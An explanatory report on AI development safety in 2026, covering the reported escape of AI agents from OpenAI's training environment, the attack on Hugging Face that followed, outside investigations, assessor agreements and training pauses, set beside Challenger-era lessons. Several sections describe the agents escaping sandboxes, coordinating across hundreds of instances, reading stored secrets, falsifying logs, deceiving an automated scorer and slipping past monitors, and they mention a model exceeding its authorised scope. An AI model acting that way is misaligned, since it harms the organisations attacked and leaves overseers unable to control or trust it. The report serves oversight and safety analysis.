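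OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most ran on a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

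### What each safeguard did

The table draws on both reports.

| Safeguard | What it was supposed to do | Did it operate? | Who noticed the failure, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network controls | Keep agents off the internet | They blocked direct connections but not the route through the package service | An internal team in May; OpenAI's investigators, after 19 July, for the second breach |
| Separation of agents | Keep each agent's work apart | No | The same team in May; on-call staff on 27 June |
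| Limits on the package service | Let agents fetch software and nothing more | No | Responders on 5 July, after the crash |
| Rebuilt package service | Close the routes found in early July | It closed those, but agents found others by 8 July | OpenAI's investigators, after 19 July |
| Sandbox around each agent | Keep the agent away from the machine running it | Not from 9 July | OpenAI's investigators, after 19 July |
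| Security alerts | Warn staff of suspicious activity | Yes on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but OpenAI reports none during the attack | Hugging Face detected the attack first |
| On-call staff | Stop dangerous runs | Not on 27 June; briefly on 5 July; yes on 19 July | OpenAI, in its later review |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | Detect plans to misbehave | It mostly covered internal coding, not research runs | OpenAI, in its later review |
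| Safeguards used in public products | Block dangerous cyber work | OpenAI had switched them off to measure the models' full ability | OpenAI knew beforehand |

The first four safeguards failed through the same package service, much as one stuck gauge disabled four safeguards at Buncefield. A reviewer who listed each safeguard's dependencies would have found the service on several lists. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and now wants separate controls for prevention, detection and response, so that agents have to defeat all of them at once.

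OpenAI's alarms worked better than its response to them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw agents on the internet 46 days before the break-in, and that staff investigated the June alert 14 days before it. In early July, the managers responsible for incident response still didn't understand that agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

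OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company improved its detection after learning what the agents had done. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 19 July, an alert came at 12.03, but staff didn't begin stopping the runs until 17.37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Under the rule OpenAI adopted in August, staff would have had to pause the work by about 13.00, before the agents reached those secrets.

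In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in public products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems. If 700 agents would otherwise have attacked, that might leave seven. But the agents shared what they found, and one discovery drew hundreds of them into the attack, so the risk from a group like this falls by less than the average agent's behaviour suggests.

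The easiest safeguard would have been a better test. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the agents' reason to cheat.

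The agents had read in a paper about ExploitGym that the scoring program would check how they reached each answer, and they did a great deal of work to deceive it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version never ran that check. The program would not have detected cheating, so the documented safeguard gave no protection and gave the agents a reason to attack.

### What OpenAI had published beforehand

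OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype. Even if the published rules were accurate, a reader could therefore learn little from them about internal development, where the danger arose.

Monitoring is a clearer example. OpenAI had long monitored its models' reasoning, but mainly when staff used them for coding. If an outsider had asked whether the company monitored reasoning, the truthful answer would have been yes. It would have been more useful to ask what share of agents with access to tools the monitoring covered. Two employees had raised nearly that point in the emails that executives ignored.

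OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had also recommended outside testing as a protection against blind spots, and the company's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gave advice on designing such tests. The playbook appeared on 29 May, three days after agents reached the internet during training. Outsiders testing a nearly finished model would have had little chance of discovering this, because the failure was in the training environment.

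### What the outside investigators could check

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back after they pointed out gaps in their data. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers could state whether anything important was missing. They said nothing important to their conclusions was missing, apart from the redactions they describe.

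On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a further, overlapping set of 1,196. They then picked 100 random messages between agents and searched their collection for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had sent well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. But many of the transcripts had gaps, so the collection held only a little over 90 per cent of the agents' messaging activity. Any auditor can use this method to check whether a company has handed over everything, provided the two sets of records come from different systems.

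The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The researchers caught these agents making mistakes and couldn't rule out that they had lied. This is a possible common-cause failure in the investigation, since a model may judge behavior acceptable if it would behave the same way. Limited time and access made this hard to avoid, but a second model from another developer could have checked a sample.

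The outside report was still valuable, partly because it disagrees with OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote that the agents' attempts to falsify records had not affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they received. Both statements could be true if the monitors read different records, but a developer has to know whether an agent can alter a record before relying on it. The reports also differ on motive. OpenAI thought the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while the outside researchers thought they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. If the outside researchers are right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the motive.

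OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions about the models' behaviour. These did not cover how effective the safeguards were or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problems, so the table above relies mostly on the company's own account. METR wants future inquiries to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

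METR depends on good relations with developers, and the researchers also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They stand by their conclusions but say this concern influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have this concern.

### Several incidents with one source

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI (2026) reported incidents at two outside testing partners, separate from the Hugging Face case. Meta had a similar problem.

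These warnings from three companies partly share a cause, so they aren't fully independent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to one testing firm, Irregular. Those misconfigurations can't explain everything, since OpenAI had trouble with two partners and the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own test environment.

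If three companies each ran their own tests and each had a 5 per cent chance of a serious misconfiguration in a year, all three would have one in the same year about once in 8,000 years. If they all used one firm's setup with the same 5 per cent chance, a misconfiguration could affect all three about once in 20 years. Sharing a tester also means that one repair can protect every customer. But an outside tester is another possible source of accidents, so a developer that hires one should review the tester's sandbox as carefully as its own.

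### California's lawsuit

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, he alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

OpenAI's account of the incident, published three months before the suit, is very different. OpenAI described an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents happened to combine. It also conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

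The figure of 80 is hard to judge without knowing what Bonta counted. Eighty break-ins at outside companies would be very hard to call outliers, but 80 attempts that a safeguard stopped might mean that OpenAI keeps good records. Punishing a company for recording many incidents could lead others to record fewer. For each incident, a court would need to know what the agent reached, which safeguard stopped it, and how long staff took to notice, and it can order a company to produce documents that a voluntary assessor may never see.

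### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November the company announced its first agreements. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
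| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model, and records of training, tests and monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety case documents | It may not publish results about internal-only models |
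| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its report. It can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal, which is useful because many refusals would be a warning sign.

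METR's policy is to take no payment from developers for independent assessments, though it accepts free computing. OpenAI also supplies computing and tools to Apollo and Transluce. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work. Its research may still be sound, but its reports are better treated as engineering help than as an audit. OpenAI also chose all four assessors, which leaves in place part of the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed by assigning auditors at random.

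The published terms provide for reports and advice. They don't give an assessor the power to stop a training run, so the consequences of a bad finding depend on OpenAI's managers and on how the public reacts.

### The dispute over access

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they meet. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the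 team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can seek official confirmation of what they learn informally. OpenAI also says it is giving assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Developers have good reasons to protect these, because a stolen model could be dangerous and giving an outside team access creates another way for it to leak.

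Security is a better reason to limit assessors' copying of a model than to limit their conversations with staff. In May, only one internal team knew that agents had reached the internet, and the managers who needed to know how significant this was did not find out. An assessor who met only staff chosen by those managers would probably have missed it too. OpenAI could reduce this problem with little effort by letting assessors pick some interviewees at random from the employee list and giving them a searchable copy of messages about safety incidents, with unrelated secrets removed.

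The agreements do not yet meet Altman's promise, but they may still become a useful first stage. Mowshowitz criticises them at length but is glad they exist and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. The same questions apply to Anthropic's evaluators, since a pledge of employee-level access means little until outsiders know which systems the evaluators can open and whom they can interview.

### The dismissal of three researchers

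The three safety researchers who wrote the open letter lost their jobs about six weeks before these agreements. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigation and says a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He says nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says he heard that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations and denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

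OpenAI maintains that it dismissed the three safety researchers over sensitive information, not safety concerns. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter and remained committed to outside evaluators. It did not give more specific reasons for the dismissals, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

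If a company doesn't explain a dismissal that involves a conversation with an assessor, the remaining employees can't tell which conversations are safe, so they have a reason to tell assessors less. The company can limit this damage by writing down in advance what staff may tell assessors, and by asking someone independent of management to review any such dismissal. The reviewer could see the evidence without publishing it.

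### The White House accord and California's SB 53

OpenAI says its agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Each layer can in principle check the one below, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so the main risk for a company that ignores its auditor is embarrassment.

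California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets penalties but does not require an outside audit. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors. They may leave out trade secrets and security details. If a developer breaks its own framework, makes a false statement about its risks or fails to report a serious incident, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

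This resembles the offshore system that Wilkinson described, in which the operator's own account becomes binding. Unlike an offshore operator, though, a Californian developer doesn't need a regulator to accept its framework first. A vague framework is therefore safer for the company than a precise one, because it is harder to violate.

SB 53's definition of a critical incident also leaves gaps. Most of its categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, and the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer during a test of hacking ability, so it is arguable whether the break-in counts. The law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the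 authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list private assessors such as METR as recipients.

### Do any of these arrangements test whether safeguards work?

SB 53 mostly covers the first of the four audit questions, whether a safeguard exists, and the company answers it in its own words. The November agreements go further. Transluce is asking whether OpenAI's alignment tests cover the right dangers, and METR has already helped with one exercise to find behaviour that OpenAI's monitors miss.

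Apollo comes closest to testing whether the safeguards reduce the risk. It is assessing four claims: that training did not reward models for working against OpenAI, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Monitors that catch 90 per cent of attempts would have only a 1 per cent chance of missing both of two attempts, but monitors that catch 30 per cent would still have a 6 per cent chance of missing all of eight. Apollo therefore needs to measure how often the monitors catch known examples before it can conclude much from a lack of detected attempts.

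Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. That is a serious omission, because in June the alarm worked but the staff who investigated it let the run continue. An assessor could test this directly by arranging, with the knowledge of one executive, for a harmless run to imitate the activity that set off the June alert. It could then time how long the people on call take to stop the run.

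## Decide whether to proceed, pause or stop

Hazard studies, reviews and outside assessments should help somebody decide whether to go ahead. A safety gate is a point that a project may not pass until it meets a stated condition. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, the engineers who knew its booster rockets best recommended waiting for warmer weather, and their managers overruled them. AI developers have recently begun to pause their own work for safety reasons, so the same questions apply to their gates.

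### What makes a gate real

Suppose the petrol depot wants to raise its delivery rate from 600 to 900 cubic metres an hour. At the new rate, the tank would overflow 80 seconds after the petrol reaches the trip level. Before anyone tests the valve, the managers set the criterion that the trip must stop the flow within that time. If they waited for the result before setting it, they could decide that a slower valve was good enough because operators usually end deliveries by hand.

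The crew then times the trip at 90 seconds, so the proposal fails. If the crew had only checked that the valve appears on the drawings, the proposal would have passed however slow the trip was. The depot's safety engineer refuses the change without needing permission from the manager who wants the extra deliveries. The depot also records the failure, the repair and the next test, so an auditor can see whether the gate has ever stopped a proposal and whether anyone has changed the limit.

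A review whose result cannot change the decision has no value for that decision. Suppose a project earns £10 million if it is safe and loses £50 million if it is not, and 10 per cent of such projects are unsafe. Going ahead without a review earns £4 million on average. The careful review from the earlier example catches 90 per cent of unsafe projects and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. If managers cancel every project that fails, the average rises to £7.6 million, so the review is worth £3.6 million. If they overrule half the failures, it is worth £1.8 million. If they always go ahead, it is worth nothing, however good the reviewers are, although engineers may still learn something from it that helps the next project.

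### The Challenger launch

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so a cold ring might not fill the gap in time at ignition. In January 1985, after a launch with the joints at 53°F (12°C), engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, found soot that had blown past the first ring.

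On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone conference not to launch Challenger with its O-rings below 53°F. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident (the Rogers Commission, 1986), one NASA official said the recommendation appalled him but he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch. Its managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. A senior manager told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to launch, without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

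The O-ring evidence looked inconclusive partly because the discussion centred on flights with damage, one of which took place at 75°F. Including the undamaged flights makes the pattern much clearer. Engineers had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. All four with joints below 65°F (18°C) had damaged or sooted O-rings, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 65°F cutoff comes from the same data, but the pattern was still a good reason to wait for a warmer day.

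Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show that its rocket was ready to fly, but that evening it had to prove that the rocket wasn't. Nobody could prove whether the joint would hold. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses, so reversing the burden more or less settled the decision.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, reasonably complained that the eve of Challenger's launch was a bad time to invent new launch criteria. If NASA and Thiokol had agreed on a minimum joint temperature months earlier, the engineers would only have had to check the temperature. But Mulloy had formally restricted launches in July 1985, after serious O-ring damage, and then waived the restriction for every flight that followed. The senior officials who gave final approval for Challenger did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

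### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA had come to accept O-ring damage, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the rings. When engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they calculated that a ring would still seal with even more damage, so they accepted the erosion. The next case then looked normal. When a worse one appeared, they analysed it and extended the acceptable range again.

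Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. She found that people had mostly followed the rules and had openly discussed the damage at successive reviews. Her account seems more convincing for the years before the launch than for the last evening, when engineers who had accepted earlier damage did object and managers outvoted them. But it is the more worrying explanation, because an honest organisation can drift in this way without anyone deciding to take a large risk. NASA did something similar with foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank, until a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

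At every review, a company can look for this drift by writing the original limit beside the current one, with the number of waivers granted since the original was set. The shuttle's original limit for erosion was zero.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, also found that managers and engineers disagreed about the chance of losing a shuttle. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. By the end of the programme it had lost two in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two was about 39 per cent on the engineers' estimate and about 1 in a million on the managers'.

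People's initial estimate of the risk affects how they respond to a warning. Suppose cold weather makes a disaster ten times as likely. An engineer who starts from 1 in 100 now puts the chance of killing the crew at 1 in 10, while a manager who starts from 1 in 100,000 puts it at 1 in 10,000. The manager can agree with the engineer about how cold affects the rubber and still see little reason to wait.

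### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR told the magazine the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets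 off an alarm, which is close to what Vaughan described at NASA.

The new criterion still depends on Anthropic's models and safeguards, but it also depends on competitors' progress, which Anthropic judges for itself. The change did not delay training, but it showed outsiders that the company could drop a criterion before having to apply it. In Anthropic's defence, a weaker promise that it means to keep may be more useful to the public than a strong one that it would abandon under pressure.

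### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI had a written criterion for stopping before its August pause. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

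Before that update, OpenAI decided in August that Astra might be Critical. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it put its largest planned run on hold. According to Help Net Security, the company wanted to assess the model's behaviour, validate the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before starting that run. These aims are sensible, but none has a numerical threshold for failure. OpenAI said the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays to its research. It started the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

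OpenAI stopped again in September after an agent used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it paused training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of AI agents then tried to break out of OpenAI's research environments. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

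The September gate was better than the August one in an important respect, because the tests could fail and did, and OpenAI made repairs before it restarted. But the result it reported afterwards was fairly narrow: it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that take more effort may remain. OpenAI judged the result itself and announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

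A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year gives some reason for caution. It found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this. An outside check of those repairs before 1 October would have made the gate much stronger.

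### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

While training was paused, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

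This is the best evidence that OpenAI has a release gate that can stop a model it wants to release. The model was better than its predecessors in a way customers would notice, but the company held it back and gave up whatever it would have earned. OpenAI did not say how often the model exceeded its scope or what rate would have been acceptable, so if it releases a later version, outsiders will be unable to tell whether the model improved or the company changed its standard. Training restarted in October, but that did not reverse the decision to withhold the model from release.

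### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) He said no particular incident had prompted this. Anthropic wants to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

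According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, but the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that a stock index was adding the company at the close, so funds that track the index had to buy.

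The post's main objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. New Claude models also went on sale that November. The post concedes that Anthropic had told investors in October that it had put off pretraining a model by more than a month. A false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. It is weaker as a gate, because Anthropic has published no test that the January decision must pass.

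### How competition weakens a gate

Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause for a month. Every risky training run causes each of them 2 units of expected harm, whoever carries it out, and a developer that continues while the other pauses takes customers worth 3 units from the other. If both pause, neither loses anything. If both continue, each loses 4. If only one continues, it gains 1 and the other loses 5. Each developer therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer pausing together to continuing together.

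But a developer would pause even alone if it stood to lose more from its own risky run than the 3 it could gain in customers. Legal liability can help by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for carelessness even when they have obeyed the safety rules. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks liability is not enough on its own, partly because a catastrophe could cost far more than any company could pay.

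OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows for this pressure. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The last condition would stop two companies with the same rule from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it requires little if the competitor has almost no safeguards.

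### Proposals for shared limits

On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for rules that would also bind their competitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Anthropic's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation. The table compares both proposals with the four parts of a gate.

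| Part of a gate | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Capability thresholds, the first based on whether people can still monitor the models | Safety and security standards for each capability level, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build the next one |
| Evidence | Perplexity, other evaluations and proof of sufficient safeguards | Risk assessments, mandatory outside tests and audits, and evaluators inside the company |
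| Authority to stop | None named | A public authority could block training, internal use or release |
| Record | OpenAI has published its own perplexity scores | Companies would have to disclose serious incidents |

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Without those details, the proposal is only an argument for having a gate. But OpenAI's reason for wanting one is convincing. It says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and a shared rule would impose the same restraint on every company.

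Anthropic's proposal is closer to a working gate because someone outside the company could refuse. Mowshowitz supports most of it but asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they are good enough. He thinks a company could easily satisfy the letter of the law, and says Anthropic already wrote one framework for California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy.

The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a new model before it speeds up the development of its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days, then with a 14-day wait the newest model could still help with research for 88 per cent of that time. A 60-day wait would cut this to 50 per cent, and a 90-day wait to 25 per cent. The company could keep using older models during the wait, and Anthropic exempts safety and security research from its trial.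 Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

Some critics want to go further. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### The case against waiting

Others think the calls for delay have gone too far. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, calls warnings of extinction "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, accepts that caution is sensible but thinks companies should manage the risks themselves. Opponents of a slowdown also warn that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. Amodei shares some of this concern and considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI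 first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

Delay also postpones the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, some patients will die because of a pause, and the decision has to count them. The argument about China is weaker against short pauses than against long ones. Six weeks is a small part of a lead of six months or more, and Mowshowitz, who estimates a larger American lead than Amodei does, thinks America also has other ways to restrain China. But several short pauses add up, and a company that can't say what would end a pause can't give a good answer to anyone who fears it will last for years.

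Going ahead can cause delay too. After the Challenger disaster, NASA did not fly another shuttle for 975 days. Even leaving aside the crew's lives, if launching in the cold raised the chance of disaster by one percentage point, it added nearly ten days of expected delay. Waiting for warmer weather might have taken a day or two.

A pause can also produce something useful. While OpenAI's agents were testing its defences in September, they found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool built into much of the software that runs websites. The flaw could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw.
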